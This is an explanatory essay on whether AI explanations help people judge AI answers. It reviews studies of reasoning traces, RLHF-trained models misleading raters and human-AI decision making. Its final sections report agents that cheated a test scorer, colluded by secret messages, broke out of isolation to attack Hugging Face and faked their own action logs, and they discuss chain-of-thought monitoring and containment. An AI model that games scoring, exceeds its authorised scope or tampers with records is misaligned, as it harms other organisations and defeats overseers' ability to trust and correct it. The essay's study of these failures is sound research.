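For each group, the paper reports recall, the percentage of correct answers that participants accepted, and precision, the percentage of accepted answers that were correct. With reasoning traces, recall was 76.0 per cent and precision was 57.9 per cent. At these rates, participants shown 100 correct and 100 wrong answers would accept 76 of the correct ones. Those 76 would make up 57.9 per cent of the answers they accepted, so they would accept about 131 in total (76 ÷ 0.579), of which about 55 would be wrong.

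The same calculation for people who saw only the answer gives 61 correct answers and 53 wrong ones. Reasoning traces raised the acceptance of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and the acceptance of wrong answers by only about 2. The paper also reports acceptance rates directly, which differ slightly from the calculated ones and show no rise in the acceptance of wrong answers.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference in percentage points |
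|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The last column measures how well people told correct answers from incorrect ones. The difference is zero for a person who accepts answers at random or accepts them all. According to the abstract, only the arguments for and against really helped people tell the answers apart, but reasoning traces did as well by this measure. People in both groups were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 53 per cent for those who saw only the answer.

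Reasoning traces led people to accept more correct answers, while the arguments for and against led them to accept somewhat more correct answers and reject more wrong ones. The arguments are therefore more useful when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a correct one, as with a dose of medicine.

The argument for the answer comes closest to the abstract's description, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers to 58 per cent. But it raised acceptance of correct answers much more. An argument for a wrong answer may contain a visible mistake or skip a step, and some participants may have noticed.

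Palod and colleagues also measure what they call false trust, the percentage of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 47.3 per cent with no explanation, 43.9 per cent with the argument for the answer and 41.9 per cent with reasoning traces. These results contradict the claim in their introduction that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. Palod and colleagues suggest that false trust was so high without an explanation because people who saw only an answer had nothing to judge it by. If so, the explanations gave people some useful information.

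### What 25 people in a group can show

These differences may be partly due to chance, because each group judged only about 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. Palod and colleagues ran significance tests, but only to compare other groups with the one that saw arguments for and against. They report no test comparing reasoning traces with no explanation, which is needed to know whether traces mislead people.

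A rough calculation from the published percentages, treating every judgement as independent, gives 95 per cent intervals for these effects. The interval for the effect of reasoning traces on the acceptance of correct answers is about 2 to 27 percentage points. For wrong answers, it runs from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 14. The improvement in discrimination between correct and wrong answers, about 15 points, has an interval from −4 to 34.

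The real uncertainty is probably larger, since each person made eight judgements and half of them concerned the same four problems. The study therefore can't rule out that reasoning traces make people accept noticeably more wrong answers, nor can it establish that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each group would have to judge about 390 wrong answers, nearly four times as many as in this study, to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point change in how often people accept them.

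Two of the paper's 12 tests of how well people judged the answers gave a significant result. People who saw only the answer judged less accurately than people who saw arguments for and against it (p = 0.032), and people who saw the one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers than people who saw both sides (p = 0.017). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the conditions had the same effect. People who saw reasoning traces did not differ significantly from those who saw both sides on any of these measures.

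Those two results are suggestive at best. Even if none of the conditions differed, 12 independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 46 per cent of the time. The significant results also come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and between problems. When Palod and colleagues compared the percentages directly, the gain in accuracy over seeing only the answer was 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero.

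Even a larger version of this experiment would not settle how people react to AI in general, because half the answers were wrong, a far higher error rate than most people would tolerate in a system they use every day. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 950 of them correct, and people accept them at the rates in the table. With no explanation, they would accept about 574 correct answers and 27 wrong ones. With reasoning traces, they would accept about 712 correct answers and still 27 wrong ones, so the traces would help. But people who had learned to rely on such a system might read less carefully and accept more of its errors.

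### What participants found helpful

Participants who saw an explanation also said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments and 56.5 per cent of the reasoning traces. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after the researchers told it to explain why R1's answer was correct. It had no access to R1's reasoning, so its explanations could match that reasoning only by coincidence.

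This is better evidence than the acceptance rates that people respond to how an explanation sounds, and the difference between these two groups is large. It also agrees with a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues cite, where people who saw explanations one at a time trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones. A chain of thought contains false starts and repeated checks, which a model can leave out when it writes an explanation afterwards. Readers seem to take a tidy argument as a better description of how a model works, even though the untidy text is at least part of what the model did.

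Participants who found a reasoning trace helpful accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged correctly about 56 per cent of the time. Those who didn't find it helpful accepted 36 per cent and judged correctly about 67 per cent of the time. Palod and colleagues take this as a sign that finding an explanation convincing makes people worse at detecting errors. But participants rated helpfulness after they had judged the answer, so calling an answer correct may have made them more inclined to say the reasoning had helped, rather than the other way round.

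People who said they couldn't solve a problem depend most on explanations. They were right 46.7 per cent of the time when they saw only the answer and 58.9 per cent when they saw the full reasoning trace, the best result of any condition. Those who saw arguments for and against were right 56.7 per cent of the time, and those who saw a one-sided argument 51.2 per cent. These subgroups are smaller still, so the order could easily change in another sample. But there is no evidence here that the people who understood least would have been better off without the trace.

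### Persuasion by design, by training and by accident

An AI explanation may persuade people because someone intended it to. In the exam study, for example, the researchers asked a model to defend every answer, including the wrong ones. Danry and colleagues went further and had a model write explanations meant to deceive.

Designing an explanation to persuade people doesn't require lying, however. A bank could try two versions of its rejection letter and keep the one that leads to fewer complaints. The number of complaints wouldn't show why applicants complained less. The letter may have shown them what they can change, which benefits everybody, or it may have just sounded more scientific, in which case the bank has exploited the same weakness as the remark about the frontal lobe.

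Research on explainable AI has a similar difficulty. According to Afroogh and colleagues, a 2016 programme by DARPA, a US Department of Defense research agency, made this research a separate field and users' trust its central objective. Researchers who judge explanations by trust alone can't tell a good one from an empty one that people like. They also have to measure whether people trust the system less when it is wrong.

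Training can unintentionally produce persuasive errors. Many developers have people compare a model's answers, then train the model to write more of what those people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This works well when the raters can recognise a good answer. Otherwise, they reward answers that look good, and the errors that remain are the ones they missed.

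In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on questions about long texts and on programming tasks, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an output was correct. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

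Without the time limit, people might have found more of the errors, but many people who use AI at work don't have a whole afternoon to check each answer. The experiment also differs from those on neuroscience and equations, where the experimenters chose the misleading material and it stayed the same. Training can test many ways of convincing people and reinforce whichever ones earn a reward, so the effect could grow as training continues.

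Later work suggests that training for a pleasant manner can also reduce accuracy. A 2025 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training language models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user. Palod and colleagues, who cite this study, suspect that the one-sided arguments in their own study were persuasive for a similar reason. Their experiment can't show this, because they had also told the model to defend the answer, and that instruction alone could have made the arguments one-sided.

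Finally, a text can persuade readers even if nobody rewarded the model for persuading them. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly to reach correct answers, and the model's chain of thought helps it do so. Palod and colleagues speculate that readers see familiar phrases from human problem-solving and assume that the answer must be right.

Researchers could separate these causes by showing people explanations from the same model before and after training on human approval, with the same instructions and the same proportion of wrong answers. If people accept more wrong answers after the training, the training is at fault. If they accept just as many as before, the cause is the instructions or how people read. Developers need to know the cause because they can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, but if training has made a model's mistakes harder for raters to notice, they may need different raters or a different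 reward.

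## Do AI explanations improve the decisions people make?

People can like an explanation without making better decisions with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable people find an explanation, from utility, which is whether it helps them achieve their goal. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that people's ratings of an AI system did not predict how well they made decisions with its help.

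Medical researchers often measure only plausibility. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one study as the most rigorous it found, in which 118 people without medical expertise each saw one of three kinds of explanation and filled in questionnaires about their understanding, trust and satisfaction. A hospital would learn from the results which kind people preferred, but not which kind leads to fewer wrong diagnoses.

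### Three conditions

To measure how useful explanations are, researchers usually compare people who decide alone, people who see the AI's advice, and people who see the advice with an explanation. Suppose three such groups of loan officers forecast whether each of 100 applicants will repay, and the bank's network is right about 80 of them. The results below are invented.

| | Alone | With the network's forecast | With the forecast and an explanation |
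|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the network when it was right (80 applicants) | 55 | 65 | 70 |
| Agreed with the network when it was wrong (20 applicants) | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Agreed in total | 65 | 75 | 85 |
| Correct forecasts | 65 | 75 | 75 |

An officer who disagrees with a wrong forecast is right, because there are only two possible outcomes. The explanation raised agreement with the network from 75 to 85 applicants, but accuracy stayed at 75 because officers accepted five more correct forecasts and five more wrong ones. In a survey, they might well say they trusted the network more, and the bank might count that as a success. The network alone would still have been more accurate than all three groups.

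An experiment can't detect this problem if the AI is never wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anyone who agreed with the AI more often was also more accurate. If the bank tested only the 80 applicants in the first row, the explanation would seem to raise accuracy from 81 to 88 per cent.

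The review of medical imaging describes a better test, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. On their own, they were right 82.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heat map. The gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the conditions one after another, so practice may also have contributed to the improvement.

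### Two early warnings

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw only its prediction, while others also saw how it weighted facts such as the number of bathrooms. People who saw a simple model's weights were better at predicting its output, so they understood it better. But they followed it no more closely when that would have helped them, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from what was unusual about the apartment.

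In the same year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues published *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, which tested people on judging the tone of reviews and on logic questions from law school admission tests. The study used AI systems about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes. People did better with AI advice than without it, but adding explanations didn't improve their results. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, as in the invented table.

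### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The meta-analysis expresses differences as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If people working alone average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 means people with AI average 65.

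On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better.

One of the studies in the analysis shows both patterns. An AI system that was right 73 per cent of the time helped people detect fake hotel reviews and, in a separate task, identify birds. With its help, people's accuracy on the reviews rose from 55 per cent to 69 per cent, still below the AI alone. Their accuracy on the birds rose from 81 per cent to 90 per cent, above the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

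Explanations from the AI made no significant difference, and neither did showing its confidence. This is weaker evidence than a single experiment that varied only the explanation, because the analysis compares experiments that also differed in their tasks and participants. Some explanations could also help and others harm, averaging out to near zero. But the result is hard to reconcile with the belief that explanations generally make people much better at using AI.

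In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* on generative AI, which writes text or makes images. They had AI agents find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that included the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments with explanations (p = 0.002).

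That result doesn't show that explanations help people spot errors. If the explanation in the bank example had persuaded officers to accept every forecast, they would have caught none of the network's mistakes, yet their accuracy would have risen from 65 to 80 per cent, a larger gain than any in the table. The researchers also tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they call these analyses exploratory. Their own checks of the agents' work covered only 30 papers at each stage.

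Preventing rare, serious mistakes can matter more than average accuracy. A hospital may reasonably keep a doctor involved even if she slightly lowers the average, as long as she prevents the rare mistakes that kill patients. To justify this, the hospital needs evidence that she does catch them.

### Clinicians with a biased adviser

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this kind of safeguard in a randomised study that *JAMA* published in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays, and asked for a diagnosis. They also showed the clinicians AI predictions, some from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Some clinicians also saw a heat map with each prediction.

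The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time without AI. The standard model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points with heat maps. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 points with heat maps. That difference of about two points between biased predictions with and without heat maps could easily be due to chance.

The maps for the biased models highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. Researchers had used such maps to find X-ray models that relied on shortcuts, but they were looking for faults and could run further tests. A clinician has to interpret the map for one patient and still decide what is wrong. Even if the map centred on the lungs, she couldn't tell from it whether the shadow there was pneumonia or fluid from heart failure.

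### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by checking, which fits these mixed results. In their experiments, people had to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. Explanations led people to accept wrong answers less often in hard mazes, which took much longer to solve than to check, but made little difference in easy ones. People also accepted wrong answers less often when they could earn more by being right.

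Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld similarly argued in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Most explanations instead describe what influenced the model.

Suppose a tenant asks an AI system whether her 40-page lease lets her leave early. If it says yes and cites clause 14, she can read that clause in a minute instead of reading the lease for an hour. If it says no clause allows it, even a well-written explanation saves her little time, because she would have to read all 40 pages to be sure. Even in the first case, reading clause 14 doesn't fully settle the question, because a later clause may cancel it.

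The effort of checking matters because most checks find nothing. If an AI system is wrong once in 20 answers and each check takes 10 minutes, its user spends 200 minutes for every error she finds. She may sensibly skip the checks if a mistake would hurt her less than losing that time. An explanation that cuts each check to one minute reduces the time to 20 minutes per error. On this account, overreliance is sometimes a reasonable decision about time, and telling people to be more careful won't do much to reduce it.

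If this account is right, explanations that point to something people can check quickly should help them tell right advice from wrong, while other explanations should mostly change how often people agree with the advice. Newer experiments can test this.

### Claims, students and trivia

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people claims to check, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false, and was wrong half the time. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

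| What participants saw with the verdict | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI's certainty | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| An explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| An explanation of the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

People could tell the verdicts apart fairly well, and neither explanation significantly changed how often they used the verdicts. But 83 per cent of people without a written explanation opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those with one. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so they may have saved people some reading without making their decisions noticeably worse. That fits the cost account, although the benefit was less effort rather than better judgement.

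Warren and colleagues credit the documents with helping people judge the AI. This is plausible, but everyone in the experiment had access to the documents. Measuring how much they helped would require a comparison group without them.

The study by Spillner and colleagues used explanations that nobody could check. The 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, using facts such as grades and debts. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Depending on their group, they saw either no explanation or the facts that had most influenced the AI's suggestion, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

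When the AI disagreed with someone's first choice, that person switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time if the AI was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong. Explanations in text and bar charts made people more likely to switch. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read text switched 76.7 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 73.3 per cent when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them but did little to help them tell good advice from bad. People with AI experience who read text were better at telling the two apart, switching 51.1 and 36.9 per cent of the time, but these subgroup figures are only descriptive.

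The cost account predicts this. Learning that the AI gave a lot of weight to a student's unpaid fees doesn't show whether he will drop out. Participants also seemed to recognise that the explanations were often not worth reading. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87 per cent of the people who passed an ordinary attention test missed it. In that task, the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read further. Overall, participants' accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent after they saw the AI's advice, but the AI alone was right in about 73 per cent of cases.

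Trivia experts did much better with AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players competed in teams with AI partners. For some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The teams were right 42.8 per cent of the time on their own and 81.7 per cent after seeing the AI output. Always picking the better of the two AI answers, which nobody could do without knowing the solution, would have scored 77.6 per cent.

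Recognising an answer is often easier than recalling it, so a player who couldn't think of a name may see at once that it fits the clues. When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often. This agrees with the cost account, but the researchers didn't assign explanations at random, and an AI system that cites clues may also give better answers. The question writers also deliberately mixed things that people find hard with things that AI finds hard, so teammates had more chances to help each other than they would in most jobs.

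### Rejecting correct advice

Researchers call the rejection of correct AI advice underreliance. It can do as much harm as overreliance, but experiments that count only how often people accept the AI's errors don't measure it. A doctor who ignored every AI warning would get a perfect score in such an experiment, even if some of those warnings would have saved a patient.

In the student study, people who had the wrong answer kept it about half the time when the AI gave them the right one. The trivia teams rarely made this mistake. By the researchers' count, they missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one 1.7 per cent of the time. But when a team's wrong answer matched that of one AI system, the match made the team more confident, and it rejected the other system's correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time.

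The trivia players knew their subject and learned during the tournament how good their AI partners were. Participants in the student study never found out whether they had been right, so they had no track record to judge the AI by. Explanations may not make up for the lack of a track record. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people hesitated to accept predictions from a model that was substantially more accurate than they were, even when it explained them.

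Their own experiment shows why lower trust isn't a good goal in itself. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. People who generally trusted chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out, so trust made no significant difference to accuracy across all the questions. With a chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same distrust would probably make people less accurate overall.

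People's sense of when to be suspicious wasn't reliable either. They disagreed more with the chatbot when they thought a question was hard for it, which helped when it was wrong but led them to reject many correct answers. Yazan and colleagues also compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one that used emojis. People agreed more with the warm chatbot's wrong answers than with the neutral one's, but they weren't significantly less accurate. This is possible because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

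### Sources, first judgements and confidence scores

If checking an answer takes too much effort, showing sources is an obvious remedy. Warren and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it listed its sources. Yet participants clicked on a source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. The presence of a link may have been enough to encourage people to think, but Kim and colleagues had chosen accurate sources, and irrelevant or invented ones may not have the same effect. In the fact-checking experiment, where the documents opened in the same window, 64 per cent of people read or at least opened both documents for every claim. The task was different, so the layout may not explain the whole difference.

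People with access to sources don't always use them, or find the right answer when they do. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 participants a web search button and tracked which pages they visited. Of these participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. Visiting more of these websites did not predict better accuracy, but consulting other AI tools did. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, such as which country has the most forest per person, so people could spend time checking and still get the answer wrong.

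Another remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's advice, so that they can't just copy it. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 along with two other ways of making people think first. Spillner and colleagues report that these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. A company may struggle to keep such a feature if its customers can choose a product without it.

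A first judgement also takes time and may be hard to give up. In the student study, people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it. All the participants whose data were analysed had to make a first choice, so the study can't show whether requiring one increased underreliance. But it suggests that researchers who test this remedy should count the correct AI answers that people reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

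Displaying uncertainty is easier, since a system can add a percentage or a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that such phrases reduced overreliance on AI answers to medical questions. But people who saw the phrases were still less accurate than people who had no AI, according to Yazan and colleagues, so the phrases only reduced the harm from using the AI.

People also respond to confidence scores that are unrelated to accuracy. Warren and colleagues balanced their claims so that the AI was wrong equally often at high and low certainty. Participants still used its verdict 62.6 per cent of the time when certainty was high and 46.5 per cent when it was low. In the trivia tournament, where a 90 per cent score from one AI system didn't mean the same as 90 per cent from another, teams that relied on confidence scores to revise an answer were right only 52.3 per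 cent of the time.

A warning that catches most of a system's errors can still make a user's decisions worse. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and marks 20 as uncertain, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones. A user who accepts the marked answers gets 12 of those 20 right. If she answers those questions herself and is right 70 per cent of the time, she gets 14 right. If she is right only half the time, she gets 10 right, fewer than if she had ignored the warning.

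### Deciding before there is an answer

The trivia tournament also tested teams' decisions about when to mute an AI partner. In one part of each game, the AI could answer on its own as soon as it was confident, and the team lost points if it was wrong. Teams had to decide whether to mute it before seeing its answer, so no explanation of the answer could help them.

Teams based these decisions mainly on how accurate the AI had recently been. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points per game than they would have if they had never muted their partners. Together, the teams got 79 per cent of the gain that perfect foresight would have given them. But they made 73 per cent of their muting decisions too late, often after the AI had already lost them points. The teams could use a partner's track record to decide when to stop trusting it, but they had to suffer some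 of its mistakes first.

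## What is lost when AI agents act and their reasoning cannot be read?

An AI agent with access to a computer can do more damage before anyone intervenes than an AI partner in a trivia game, where muting it too late loses the team a few points. This is because the agent's actions take effect whether or not anyone has read an explanation of them. People can still monitor the agent's written reasoning while it works, in order to stop it, or read the reasoning afterwards to find out why the agent acted as it did.

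### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is unusually well documented. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote METR's report after six days at OpenAI's offices.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit a given software weakness. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was meant to work alone, without internet access, but many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Some of these agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to get a passing score by cheating.

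Agents also got onto the internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they reached production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95 per cent of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

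Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent. The company didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day, a week after the agents lost their access.

### What the written reasoning added

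At first, Hugging Face had only records of the agents' actions. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 events. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's account, wrote in late July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test and might not have considered this cheating. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chain of thought. These transcripts suggest a different account on both points.

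Within hours of setting up the message board, many agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task, so they didn't need to steal answers. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its answer the wrong way. They searched Hugging Face largely for information about this scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI never ran such a check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had.

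Without the reasoning, an investigator would have seen agents that had an answer, didn't submit it and spent days attacking another company. The messages between agents partly explain this, but they are terse and full of private abbreviations. The chain of thought connects the actions to a mistaken belief about the test.

METR had an AI system tag the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. A motive here is just an aim the agent wrote down, and most agents had several.

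| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploration in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

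The AI system judged that about 60 per cent of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 per cent by solutions or records of other attempts. The investigators had no time to check these figures carefully, and the two motives are hard to separate because a record of another attempt might also reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI also reviewed the agents' reasoning, but described the attack in its report as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Reading the reasoning narrowed the possible motives but did not establish which mattered most.

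The answer affects what OpenAI should change. If the agents were looking for solutions, OpenAI could make the solutions harder to find. That would do little to stop agents that already have the answers and are trying to find out how the scorer works. Removing the impossible tasks or explaining the scoring might help more with those agents.

The reasoning also shows that many agents recognised the attack as off limits. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Clearer instructions might help an agent that misunderstands its limits, but these agents understood theirs and carried on. METR looked for such remarks in only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it can't say exactly how common they were.

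Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face had concluded from the records that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The reasoning gives this some support. One agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, although it kept using stolen credentials.

Some agents faked entries in the records of their own actions. In the cases METR examined, the agents always wrote that they wanted to fool the scorer. To someone who saw only the faked entries, this would look like an attempt to deceive investigators. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide anything from people, such as innocent descriptions attached to malicious files.

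The records show that no agent alerted a human, but only the reasoning shows that between three and six agents considered it. Some wrote that it wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to do it. OpenAI could give agents a way to report problems, but very few of these agents thought of alerting anyone.

The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to establish the motives behind the behaviour and how training produced them. METR's own investigation did not cover the role of training, but OpenAI looked into it by reviewing reasoning and actions from past training runs. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs behind the research model. This gives OpenAI something to correct in training,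 whereas a record of the July attack alone would have shown what the finished model did but not how training led to it.

### How far investigators could trust it

An agent's stated motive may not be what caused its action, just as a model may leave out the hint that determined its answer. But these agents wrote openly about cheating, and METR found no evidence that they tried to disguise their chain of thought, which is surprising because a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR suggests that the agents may have learned to disregard that possibility because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought.

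Some of the reasoning was already hard to follow. METR marked several passages whose meaning it had to guess, and left out one about faking records because even a paraphrase would have suggested more certainty than METR had.

There was also far too much text for people to read, with many transcripts running to millions of pieces of text, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This model was one of the two that had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When one agent gave a malicious file a harmless description, the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved it.

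METR didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. The human investigators checked selected passages of the agents' reasoning and had to rely on AI summaries for the rest. They needed readable text to explain the agents' motives, but even with it they couldn't confirm every part of their explanation themselves.

### Reading it in time

OpenAI wasn't monitoring the agents' reasoning closely enough to prevent the attack. The company already had AI systems that search chains of thought for misbehaviour, but it had used them mainly on internal coding work. It says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

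That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. But it is OpenAI's own judgement about an attack it had already studied, and the report gives no figure for the system's false alarms. A day's warning would have been valuable because, on 11 July, the share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within hours.

An alarm also has to lead to a decision. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board in an ExploitGym run, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed warnings. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity that triggered it.

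### The case for containment

The staff who saw the June alert knew what the agents were doing and could have stopped them without knowing why they were doing it. This supports the view that OpenAI needed stronger barriers more than it needed insight into its models. An agent without a route to the internet can't attack another company, whatever its motive. Hugging Face also shut the agents out on 13 July without knowing whose they were.

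Preliminary results from OpenAI's later experiments also support two safeguards that don't require anyone to understand the agent's internal computation. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the software and instructions it uses in its products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also tried a system in which a second model reviews risky actions before they take effect. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

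The argument is convincing for attacks like this one. It is a practical version of the deflationary argument, with a barrier in place of a person who checks the output. However, OpenAI had believed its test environment was isolated, and the agents found weaknesses that nobody there knew about. Hugging Face's defence was also only part of the reason the attack ended. Most of the agents had stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine.

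Agents can tamper with the records of their actions. METR found faked entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. All the fakes it found were small, obvious tests, but METR can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless OpenAI means a different set of logs. The agents discussed these tests in their reasoning, so investigators could compare what an agent wrote there with what the record contained.

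Containment helps least when an agent misuses access it needs for its job. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi, describes how a model that helps with AI research could alter test results or mislead researchers about an experiment. Such actions may look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm.

Suppose an agent with permission to edit a safety test removes three questions, and the record shows the edit but not the reason. If a researcher could read the agent's reasoning, she might see that it removed them as duplicates, which she could check in a minute, or because the new model fails them, which would reveal an attempt to hide a fault. Without the reasoning, she has to work out for herself whether each edit makes sense. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 2,000 edits a week would take 500 hours.

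### Better behaviour for less visible reasons

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was not involved in the July attack. In OpenAI's tests, Astra violated restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that result is less reassuring because Astra's reasoning was also harder to monitor.

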